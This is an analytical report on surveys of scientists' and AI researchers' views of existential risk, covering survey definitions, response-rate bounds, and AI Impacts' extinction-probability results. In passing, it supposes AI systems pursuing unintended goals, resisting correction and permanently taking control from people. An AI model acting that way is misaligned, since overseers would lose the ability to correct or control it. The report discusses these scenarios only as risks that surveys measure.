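# Do scientists and engineers treat existential risk as a mainstream concern, and does it matter if they do not?

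## What the question means and how surveys can answer it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term into wide use, argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) that nature is a minor source of such risk, since humanity has survived asteroids, eruptions and earthquakes for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks most of the risk comes from human activity, especially future technologies such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. If he is right, scientists and engineers work more closely with the sources of this risk than anyone else, so it is worth knowing how many of them think about it.

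A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm that humanity might survive and recover from. The Spanish flu of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, but Bostrom points out that it barely shows on a graph of world population.

AI could in principle cause either a catastrophe or an existential catastrophe. If criminals used an AI system to break into the software that runs power grids, and several countries lost electricity for weeks, many people would die. This would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because engineers would rebuild the grids. It would be an existential catastrophe if governments and companies handed more and more decisions to AI systems far more capable than people, the systems pursued ends nobody chose, and people could never take back control, even if everyone stayed alive. In biology, a modified flu virus that escaped from a laboratory and killed as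 many people as the Spanish flu would be a catastrophe, while an engineered disease would be an existential catastrophe if it killed everyone or left too few survivors ever to rebuild. Bostrom concedes that such scenarios are speculative and that no rigorous method gives them precise probabilities, but he denies that this makes them negligible.

To explain why extinction differs from other catastrophes, Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined one nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much bigger one between the first war and the second, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing. The argument depends on how much weight future people deserve. A researcher who gives them little weight could reasonably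 treat a severe pandemic as roughly as serious as extinction.

How a survey defines existential risk affects what it measures. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, objects to defining existential catastrophe simply as human extinction, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and the disaster would be dying out early. The US Congress defined existential risk as extinction alone in its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as Pielke (2024) recounts in *Global Existential Risks*. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* describes a survey that asked about disasters "on the level of all-out nuclear war", so agreement does not show that a researcher thinks AI could cause extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a much higher chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (20%) than of extinction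 (6%), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

### Four meanings of "mainstream concern"

Imagine a researcher, Marta, who trains AI models to read hospital scans. She has awareness of existential risk because she once heard a talk on it and can explain the basic worry, that an AI system more capable than its makers might pursue a goal they did not intend and resist correction. When asked how likely such a disaster is this century, she says 5%. Her answer expresses belief, the judgement that a risk is real, which surveys often record as a probability.

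However, Marta writes that her greatest worry about AI is that hospitals will trust scan readers that work badly for some patients. She therefore fails the test of priority, which requires ranking the risk above other concerns for attention or money. She also fails the test of practice, which requires doing something different at work because of the risk. She still trains the same models and tests them in the same way. Marta would count as concerned in a survey about her probability but not in a survey about her greatest worry, even though both would record her views correctly.

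Awareness is harder to measure than it sounds, because a question that mentions a risk also tells people about it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey that avoided naming AI. The Observatory asked 300 American adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted as aware anyone who named AI or something like it. One reader objected that a person may know the claims about AI and still think three other dangers more likely, so the question partly measures belief. The Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it made much difference, and called its method rough.

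Practice is even harder to interpret, because the reason for a person's behaviour is seldom visible. A microbiologist may work at a sealed cabinet to help prevent a pandemic, or only to comply with the law and protect the people at the next bench.

There is no agreed percentage at which a concern becomes mainstream in a profession, and the same figure means different things for different survey questions. Awareness of existential risk would be very low if only 10% of AI researchers had heard of it, but if 10% named it as their greatest worry, it would be among the most common answers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted thousands of answers about researchers' greatest worry into 51 categories in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and the largest category, malicious use, drew only about 11%.

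The numbers matter because of what may be called the awareness argument. Technical researchers choose what to build and are often the first to see how it could go wrong. If few of them know that work in their field could contribute to an existential catastrophe, few will look for safer methods or warn anyone else, and efforts to reduce the risk will be weaker. Sundaram (2023) argues along these lines in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*. She suspects that many scientists, busy in their own specialities, "may not ever have heard of existential risk", and wants universities to teach it. elte (2023) makes a similar case in *Preliminary investigations on if STEM and EA communities could benefit*, written on behalf of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies.

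The argument starts from the factual claim that awareness is low. Showing that few researchers believe the case for worry, or treat it as a priority, would not establish this. Researchers who know the case and find it weak do not need an introductory course, and those who accept it but keep quiet have a different problem. Sundaram writes that many established scientists seem to have private concerns they are uneasy about voicing. If so, public statements will understate belief, and confidential surveys should measure it more accurately.

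### What survey figures can establish

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it. Even this figure depends on what counts as answering. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in 2024. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were in the final data. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a rival survey, gives the same study a rate of 4%, which matches the share in the final data.

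A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022), an overview from the American professional body for pollsters, notes that some of the least biased surveys have had unimpressive response rates. Experiments comparing quick surveys that got few replies with slow ones that got many have found few significant differences. The harm comes from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not.

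Pollsters usually try to correct for uneven response rates by weighting, so that an under-represented group counts for more. Weighting works only if the people in each group who answered think like those who did not, and researchers can rarely check this. *Selection in Surveys* reports a case where they could, because administrative records showed the true outcomes for both participants and non-participants in a survey about work during the COVID-19 pandemic. A large bias remained even after the results were corrected for observable differences between participants and non-participants.

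In surveys about existential risk, the most likely cause of such bias is self-selection, when people decide whether to answer based on their views of the topic. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* sets out the theory that people interested in a topic cooperate more readily, and that payment should narrow the gap by giving everyone else a reason to take part. Foresight's survey risked self-selection by revealing its topic in its title, "Help Foresight improve our work on existential risks". AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, tries to avoid the problem. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid people to respond.

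AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result, but weaker evidence about people who ignored the invitation because they thought the subject silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which such people might have made up a tenth of non-respondents, but doubts the figure is that high.

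Answers can also change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme case when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people were asked in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they were asked in odds. Readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the very unlikely events given as examples lowered the answers more. A member of the institute's staff expected wording to affect experts less than the public, but this was a prediction, not a measurement. AI Impacts deals with framing by giving randomly chosen groups of respondents different versions of a question, which shows how much the wording changes the answers but not which version is right.

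When some people don't respond to a survey, a formula can give the range of possible results. Suppose a fraction *r* of those invited answer, and a share *p* of those who answer hold some view. The share among everyone invited is then between *rp*, if none of those who didn't answer hold the view, and *rp* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do. Dominitz and Manski (2024) apply this reasoning to election polls in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*.

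Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, 200 answer, and 100 of those call extinction a serious risk. The survey shows only that at least 100 of the 1,000 hold this view and at least 100 do not, so the true share could be anything from 10% to 90%, although the usual headline would be 50%. That range is 1 − *r* wide, where *r* is the response rate, or 80 percentage points here. A larger survey with the same response rate, such as 20,000 answers from 100,000 researchers, would leave the range just as wide.

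Only a higher response rate, or an assumption about the silent 800, can narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 800 who did not answer | Share of all 1,000 who hold the view |
|---|---|
| None | 10% to 90% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them hold it | 34% to 66% |
| They are no more likely to hold it than those who answered | 10% to 50% |
| They think exactly like those who answered | 50% |

The newspaper headline depends on the last row but usually omits it. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College interviewed 1,532 American voters, about 1.4% of those they had called, and reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski show that, with no assumption about the people who did not respond, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in that poll was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

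That is the worst case, and polls are normally much closer to the truth. But an election eventually shows how far off a poll was, and nothing similar will ever check a survey of researchers' opinions about extinction, so the worst case still matters. When fewer than half of those invited reply, *rp* must be below one half and the upper limit must be above it. Such a survey can refute the claim that nobody in a field is worried, but it cannot show whether most people are without some assumption about those who did not reply.

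The formula also treats people's answers as accurate and covers only those who received an invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, offered their questionnaire only in English, so they could learn little about researchers who do not read English.

### Who has asked, and from what standpoint

Many of the people who have surveyed AI researchers about existential risk already had a view on it. AI Impacts acknowledges its links to the AI safety community, the researchers who work on preventing AI disasters. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), starts from the complaint that even experts are sceptical of research on catastrophic risk.

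O'Donovan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London, start from the opposite complaint, that a few powerful people have pushed speculative dangers to the front of public debate. Karanam sorted most of the free-text answers to the team's survey, and in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* traces talk of existential risk to "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

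The choice of question reflects these standpoints. AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or something similar, which measures belief. The London team asked for the one thing that worried people most, which measures priority. It argues that demanding a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. Some respondents agree with that criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that there should be at least one survey of whether AI researchers take the possibility seriously.

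Both questions are worth asking, but it is a mistake for either side to present its figure as a refutation of the other's, because a researcher like Marta would be counted in both without contradicting herself. Nearly all of this dispute is about AI. Studies of life scientists mostly cover misuse and accidents, and hardly anyone has surveyed nanotechnologists or geoengineers about existential risk.

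## Surveys across several fields of science and engineering

Very little survey evidence about existential risk exists for technical fields outside AI and biology. The survey most relevant to the awareness argument is a small one that elte reported for the Foresight Institute in 2023. Foresight's network consists mostly of scientists and entrepreneurs working on computation, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, longevity and space technology. The institute was considering whether to bring them into closer contact with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and is a main funder of existential risk work.

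### The Foresight Institute's inquiry

At two effective altruism conferences, elte talked to about 20 people who carry out or coordinate research on existential risk, mainly from AI and biology. All of them saw a gap between people like themselves and other scientists. All but one thought more contact would help, and the exception thought AI researchers already had enough. Three people warned that badly run meetings could widen the gap, because scientists might see concern about risk as an attempt to hold back progress. Linda Linsefors, who works on expanding the field of AI safety, commented on elte's post that many people worried about existential risk, including her, do want AI progress to slow down. She thought it would be a mistake to play this down to find common ground.

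These conversations are weak evidence of how much scientists know, because the people describing scientists were all risk researchers. In addition, elte suspects that her phrasing encouraged them to agree with her.

Foresight also sent a survey to about 1,800 people in its network, and 41 (2.3%) answered. One question was about effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

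| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Familiar with effective altruism, existential risk and/or longtermism | 78% |
| A little familiar with them | 19% |
| Not aware of them | 3% |
| Works in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 86% |
| Involved with the effective altruism community | 45% |
| These ideas have far to go before mainstream science and technology takes them in | 90% |
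| Both communities could benefit from more interaction | 80% |

Many of those who wanted more contact thought that scientists and engineers had not come across these ideas and needed to. One respondent said they were among the researchers who did not clearly understand the ideas. Others expected technology to do more than governments to reduce existential risk, so they wanted technologists involved. Some thought effective altruists had good ideas but could not carry them out, while engineers had the skills but little sense of what was worth doing. Respondents also hoped that contact would draw scientists into policy, or away from projects that investors chose for quick returns.

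On the other side, some respondents said that the effective altruism community already contained plenty of scientists and engineers. This may be true, but it does not show that plenty of scientists and engineers know about existential risk, because a movement of 10,000 people could consist entirely of engineers and still include hardly any of the world's engineers. Others worried that the movement would spread its efforts too thinly, or thought that independent institutes like Foresight were more useful if they did not all follow one set of priorities. A few doubted that anyone can predict technology far enough ahead to make the discussion productive, or feared that efforts to reduce existential risk could increase it. One person, who evidently knew the ideas and rejected them, wanted Foresight to debunk popular claims about existential risk, especially those used to argue for slowing technology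 down.

### Does a low response rate show low awareness?

The survey's title mentioned existential risk, and elte suggests that the small number of replies could mean very few people in the network had heard of it. The reasoning seems to be that those who had would have been keen to answer.

The replies alone cannot establish what share of the whole network was familiar with the ideas. About 32 of the 41 respondents said they were. If none of the other 1,759 people were, the share would be about 2%, and if all of them were, it would be over 99%.

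The true share of familiar people in the network depends on how willing they were to answer. There were 64 of them if half answered and 1,600 if one in 50 did.

| Share of familiar people who answered | Number familiar in the network | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 4% |
| 20% | 160 | 9% |
| 10% | 320 | 18% |
| 4% | 800 | 44% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 89% |

So elte's suggestion is right only if people who knew about existential risk were unusually willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Jessica Wen, co-director of High Impact Engineers, commented that a survey would usually get about a 10% response rate. At that rate, 18% of the network would have been familiar with the ideas, which is low but not negligible.

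Another survey shows that few people may reply even when they know the subject well. Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) describes a questionnaire about global risks that went to 250 members of the International Observatory on the Social Impacts of AI and Digital Technology. Only 10 of them (4%) replied. The observatory studies how technology affects society, so its members are unlikely to have ignored the questionnaire because they didn't know technology could do harm. The response rate was 45% among experts who had volunteered for the survey or whose colleagues had nominated them. Willingness to take part probably depends a lot on people's ties to the organisers, and not only on what they know.

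A reader asked elte for her impression of the researchers she works with, apart from the survey results. She said they were generally "very aware of potential risks with their technologies", but she thought they got caught up in their daily work and did not reflect much on those risks. She wondered if they felt powerless or thought the risks were somebody else's responsibility. This sounds more like a failure to consider risks in daily work than a lack of awareness. However, a researcher can know that a technology is risky without having heard that it might end humanity, so her impression does not rule out low awareness of existential risk in particular.

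### Other problems with the Foresight survey

Even with a perfect response rate, the familiarity question would have been hard to interpret because it combined three ideas. A neurotechnologist who knew effective altruism only as a movement that compares charities could truthfully say she was familiar with "Effective Altruism, Existential Risk and/or Longtermism" without having heard of existential risk. The question about whether the ideas have far to go has the same problem. David Nash, another commenter, thought it would be better to connect scientists with people who work on existential risk than with effective altruism as a whole, since most people care about only some of the movement's ideas.

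The 90% figure, the one most likely to be quoted as evidence that existential risk is not a mainstream concern, reflects respondents' judgments of the scientific mainstream rather than their own views. Nearly half of the respondents were involved in effective altruism, and members of any movement tend to think that the wider world has yet to catch up with it. The question also did not define what it would mean for science to take in the ideas, so some respondents might have been thinking of scientists who had never heard of existential risk, and others of scientists who had heard of it and carried on as before.

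Only one woman answered, and most respondents were men living in the United States. Wen called the survey one of men more than of the "STEM community", and doubted that such a community exists, since scientists and engineers have so many specialities. Grouping them hides whether, for example, nanotechnologists know less about existential risk than programmers do. She also wanted to know the respondents' ages, because she thinks effective altruism lacks mid-career perspectives. elte replied that she agreed there was no single STEM community and would now describe the results as coming from Foresight's own network. She had not collected data on age or ethnicity. She had called the inquiry informal and preliminary from the start, and said she was glad she had published it because of the criticism it attracted.

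The survey shows that some technically trained people know about existential risk and disagree about what to do, but it provides almost no evidence about how common that knowledge is.

### Future Earth's surveys of global risks

Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, ran a better-documented survey on a broader subject. In autumn 2019 it asked scientists in 52 countries to rate 30 global risks by their likelihood and impact over the next ten years, and 222 responded, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Experts identify the five most important risks to the planet* (2020).

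The full results are in Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2020* (2020). Extreme weather ranked first for both likelihood and impact, and climate change, biodiversity loss and water crises filled the next three places in both rankings. No technological risk was in the top ten for either. When the scientists suggested risks missing from the survey, the seven main themes included inequality, nationalism and overpopulation, but no specific technology.

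Future Earth repeated the exercise in 2021 with 35 risks. The organisers invited 1,277 people and used 219 responses (17%). Technological risks had risen, with digital inequality, digital power concentration and cybersecurity failure among the ten most likely. Weapons of mass destruction ranked last for likelihood but sixth for impact. The project's web page, Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Initiative*, lists no later round.

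The surveys did not ask about existential risk, so these rankings do not show that scientists dismiss it. Future Earth took its definition of a global risk from the World Economic Forum, which surveys business and political leaders every year. The definition covers any uncertain event that could cause "significant negative impact for several countries or industries within the next 10 years". It would include a debt crisis in a few large economies, from which humanity would recover, but not a disaster that could kill everyone in 2060, because that is more than 10 years away.

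The rating scale also makes existential risks hard to see. A physicist might think there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. On the 2021 questionnaire, she would have to express this under "adverse outcomes of technological advances", an item that also covered biotechnology, geoengineering, brain-computer interfaces and quantum computing. She might rate it 1 out of 5 for likelihood (very unlikely) and 5 for impact (catastrophic). If she rated extreme weather 5 for both, it would rank above AI on likelihood and equal to it on impact, even if she thought extinction would be thousands of times worse. A colleague who had never thought about extinction could give the same answers.

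One question came closer to asking about existential risk. It asked which risks people could commit to within ten years that might later lead to "irreversible or catastrophic outcomes". Wynes, Garard and Fajardo (2022) report in *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk by Both Scientists* that failure to act on climate change was the most common answer, with more than three times as many mentions as biodiversity loss, which came second. Respondents answered in their own words, so the results are reasonable evidence of which long-term dangers come to mind first. But an irreversible outcome need not be existential. For example, sea levels could stay high for thousands of years while people moved inland and rebuilt.

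The choice of scientists probably matters too. *Too Big to Ignore* (Garschagen, Wood and colleagues, 2020) reports that 33% of respondents to the 2019 survey came from the natural sciences and 27% from the social sciences. Only 16% were physical scientists, and 4% (about nine people) worked in technology. Wynes and colleagues acknowledge that environmental experts were over-represented in 2021 as well, despite attempts to recruit others, but they found that expertise did not significantly predict the high ratings for environmental risks. The World Economic Forum's respondents, who mostly knew about economics and business, also rated these risks highly. These findings are good evidence against the suspicion that environmental scientists exaggerated the risks in their own field, but they do not show how people who build AI systems or engineer viruses would rate the dangers of their work.

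The two rounds also suggest that recent events strongly affect such rankings. In autumn 2019, infectious disease was not in the top ten for either likelihood or impact. By summer 2021, after more than a year of COVID-19, it was fifth for likelihood and third for impact. Since the scientists ranked infectious disease fairly low just before a pandemic began, their low ranking of technological risks is not strong evidence that those risks are small.

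A survey of Nobel laureates found a similar order of concerns. Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike?* (2017) reports the views of 50 prizewinners in science, medicine and economics, out of about 235 then living. Asked to name the biggest threat to humankind, one in three mentioned the environment or overpopulation, 23% mentioned nuclear war, and 8% mentioned medical threats such as pandemics and antibiotic resistance. Two people named AI. Because the question asked for the biggest threat, it didn't measure how many laureates believed each threat was real. One wrote of several unlikely but "quite existential" threats, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The survey is also nine years old, from a time when AI was far less capable, and laureates are not typical scientists.

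### Nanotechnologists, physicists, chemists and engineers

The most relevant survey of researchers in a physical science about their own field's dangers is *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007). The team posted a questionnaire to roughly 1,000 American researchers who had written frequently cited papers on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Of these, 363 replied, a response rate of 39.5%. The team also put the same questions to 1,015 members of the public by telephone.

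The questionnaire listed seven possible harms from nanotechnology, three of which could be catastrophic: an arms race, use by terrorists, and self-replicating robots. The last is the field's best-known extinction scenario, in which tiny robots multiply out of control and consume the living world. The scientists worried less than the public about all three, but more about pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues link this greater worry to a debate among scientists and policymakers about the lack of research on the safety of nanomaterials.

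About 5% of the researchers and 10% of the public regarded tiny robots as a risk, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). It was the lowest-ranked risk in both groups. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, so the share among all those invited could in theory be anywhere from about 2% to 62%. A figure close to 5% is much more plausible, because the questionnaire also covered the benefits of nanotechnology and people worried about robots had no obvious reason to avoid it.

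The result measures belief rather than awareness, since the researchers who did not consider such robots a risk may have known the scenario well and found it far-fetched. In another expert survey, *Opinion on Nanotechnology*, respondents also saw the greatest risks in public health and the environment. They treated these as separate from what the researchers called social risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in weapons.

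There seems to be no comparable survey of physicists about catastrophic risks from their own field, even though physics made nuclear weapons possible. Fetter, Garwin and von Hippel (2018), in *Nuclear weapons dangers and policy options*, wrote that most physicists turned their attention away from the nuclear threat after the Cold War. In Physics Today's *Physicists need to be talking about nuclear weapons*, two founders of a physicists' coalition that campaigns on the issue judged that self-questioning in the profession "currently seems muted". The founders are well placed to notice, but campaigners often think their colleagues are too quiet.

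An assembly of Nobel laureates met in July 2025 to discuss preventing nuclear war, and three of them later presented its recommendations to 600 young scientists at Lindau in Germany, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026). By the time Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* went to press, 129 laureates, including 39 physicists, had signed the assembly's declaration. The signatures are evidence that these laureates are concerned, but they don't measure what share of their professions agrees.

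A survey of physicists would be feasible. *Advocacy for Physics and for Physicists* (Bennett, 2025) reports an informal survey of American Physical Society members, prompted by cuts to US science funding. Researchers can also sample scientists at random. For *Public Perspectives on Nuclear Security* (Herron and Jenkins-Smith, 1998), they wrote to randomly selected people from the directory *American Men and Women of Science* as part of a study of attitudes to nuclear security. Researchers could ask a similar sample today a few questions about existential risk and get answers from several fields at once.

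Chemistry also appears to lack a survey of this kind, although chemists have discussed their awareness of misuse for years. One example is Chemistry World's *Are we sufficiently aware of the potential for chemistry to be misused?* Another, *Education, outreach, and codes of conduct to further the norms and obligations*, from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, cites a 2002 recommendation to make scientists more aware of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons. Such appeals suggest that some chemists thought awareness was too low, but they do not measure it. They are also about weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not about extinction.

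It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed engineers about existential risk. Wen gives some informal evidence, reporting that people with an engineering background responded well when her group introduced the subject at universities. But those who attend such sessions may already be curious, and a good reception does not show how many had heard of existential risk beforehand. Wen also says that work on reducing existential risk needs electrical, mechanical and materials engineers, particularly experts in semiconductors. If so, low awareness among engineers could leave some of that work short of people, but nobody can say how likely this is without surveying them.

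## Surveys asking AI researchers how likely extinction is

The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers date from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told AlexChalk in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" that October. They do not seem to have appeared since. The creator of the Manifold betting question *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) was still waiting for them in March 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers.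 The best available figures therefore date from three years ago, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

### How the survey works

For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found working email addresses for 18,459, of whom 2,778 (15%) answered. For the smaller 2022 round, the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published in 2021 at two of those conferences, and 738 (17%) answered.

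To find out whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 or a charity donation of the same value. The invitation did not mention risk, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions, so most people decided whether to take part without knowing it would.

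Nearly all respondents answered a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume such machines would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The first asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first but asked only about the next 100 years. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording.

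About 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. Under this design only a quarter or a half of them answered any one version, which has led some readers to think, wrongly, that most respondents skipped the question.

The phrase about disempowerment would also cover a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently control everything that happens to them. The direct questions therefore measure belief in existential risk, as defined earlier, and not only in extinction.

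### What researchers answered in 2023

| Question | Number who answered | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

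According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That 5% is a median, which means only that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 30% and 70%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 21%. If the two highest answers were 6% and 7% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would be about 4%.

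The real answers look more like the first group. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the first direct question ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. Some AI researchers see no risk, and a few think disaster is more likely than not. Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so anyone who asks a chatbot about this risk may wrongly conclude that experts agree.

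The headlines also shortened "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". AI Impacts acknowledges that this can mislead. It does not know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

The people asked about losing control of AI and causing such a disaster that way gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI causing one in any way gave 5%. This looks illogical, because losing control is only one of the ways and cannot be more likely than all of them together. But the two groups' answers were closer than their medians. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share giving at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half. Here the shares were 47% and 51%,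 and chance could explain a gap of that size between two random groups.

The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both fell in a year when many prominent researchers signed public warnings about AI. The 2023 survey invited a wider pool of researchers, but those who had published at the two original conferences answered much like everyone else, so this change probably does not explain the fall.

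Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher can expect AI to cure diseases and make most people richer, and also think there is a 1 in 20 chance of disaster.

The respondents also put other concerns ahead of existential risk. The team asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe ranked seventh for extreme concern, and AI systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing people's role in decisions ranked tenth. The survey's organisers take existential risk seriously, yet their results fit what O'Donovan and colleagues found,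 that only about 3% of AI researchers put that risk first.

The team also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, which bears directly on the awareness argument. More than half said "almost entirely" (11%) or "to a large extent" (44%). Many AI researchers evidently think that outsiders worry for bad reasons, even though a typical respondent would not rule out catastrophe. The question did not specify which concerns, so respondents may have had different worries in mind, such as robots that turn evil.

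These results don't measure awareness of existential risk, because a researcher who had never heard of it could answer 5% after a few seconds' thought. Respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median answer as everyone else.

### Support for safety research and for slower progress

In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did. The figure was 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, so most of the change came before ChatGPT. The 2016 figure is less certain because only 167 people answered that question.

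AI researchers can support safety research without being concerned about extinction. The team defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI systems, which would include making a medical system less likely to misdiagnose women. In 2023, the team listed bias in AI as an example of a safety topic for only half of the respondents, and this made no difference to the results.

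A better test of attitudes to existential risk used an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with highly capable systems "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is the problem of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A majority of respondents called it a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and a majority thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many of them agree with safety researchers that alignment is important, but do not give it enough priority to change what they do.

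Respondents were evenly divided about the pace of AI. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress (only 5% "much slower"), 27% the current speed and 39% faster.

Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The difference from the earlier 35% is not reliable evidence of a trend, because someone could want companies to stop building ever more powerful models and still want faster progress in AI for medicine.

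### Funding, framing and guesswork

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two major funders of work on existential risk, paid for the survey. Scientific American pointed out its links with effective altruism, and some critics suspect that the organisers wanted alarming results. Grace replies for AI Impacts that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money goes to paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on this and then feel obliged to bias the results.

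This is a good answer to the charge of biasing the results, especially as the team published its questions and the anonymised answers, and registered its analysis plan in advance. But funders can shape what the public knows without influencing any answers. If surveys about extinction are easier to fund than surveys about AI in hiring, newspapers will report more on what researchers think about extinction.

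Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, declined to take part, and Scientific American reports that he objected to how the survey frames the subject. The general question does ask people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Someone who sees an even chance that it will exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk from it at 2.5%. But the three direct questions do not make this assumption, and their medians are no lower.

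Grace's main response to concerns about framing effects is that four questions gave similar results. She also points out that half of the respondents had considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. These points suggest that small changes in wording matter little, but all four questions name extinction and ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether those shared features affect the answers.

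In the same survey, a larger difference in wording produced answers decades apart. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this 69-year gap as a serious limitation of expert surveys. Nobody knows whether very differently worded questions about extinction would produce a gap as large.

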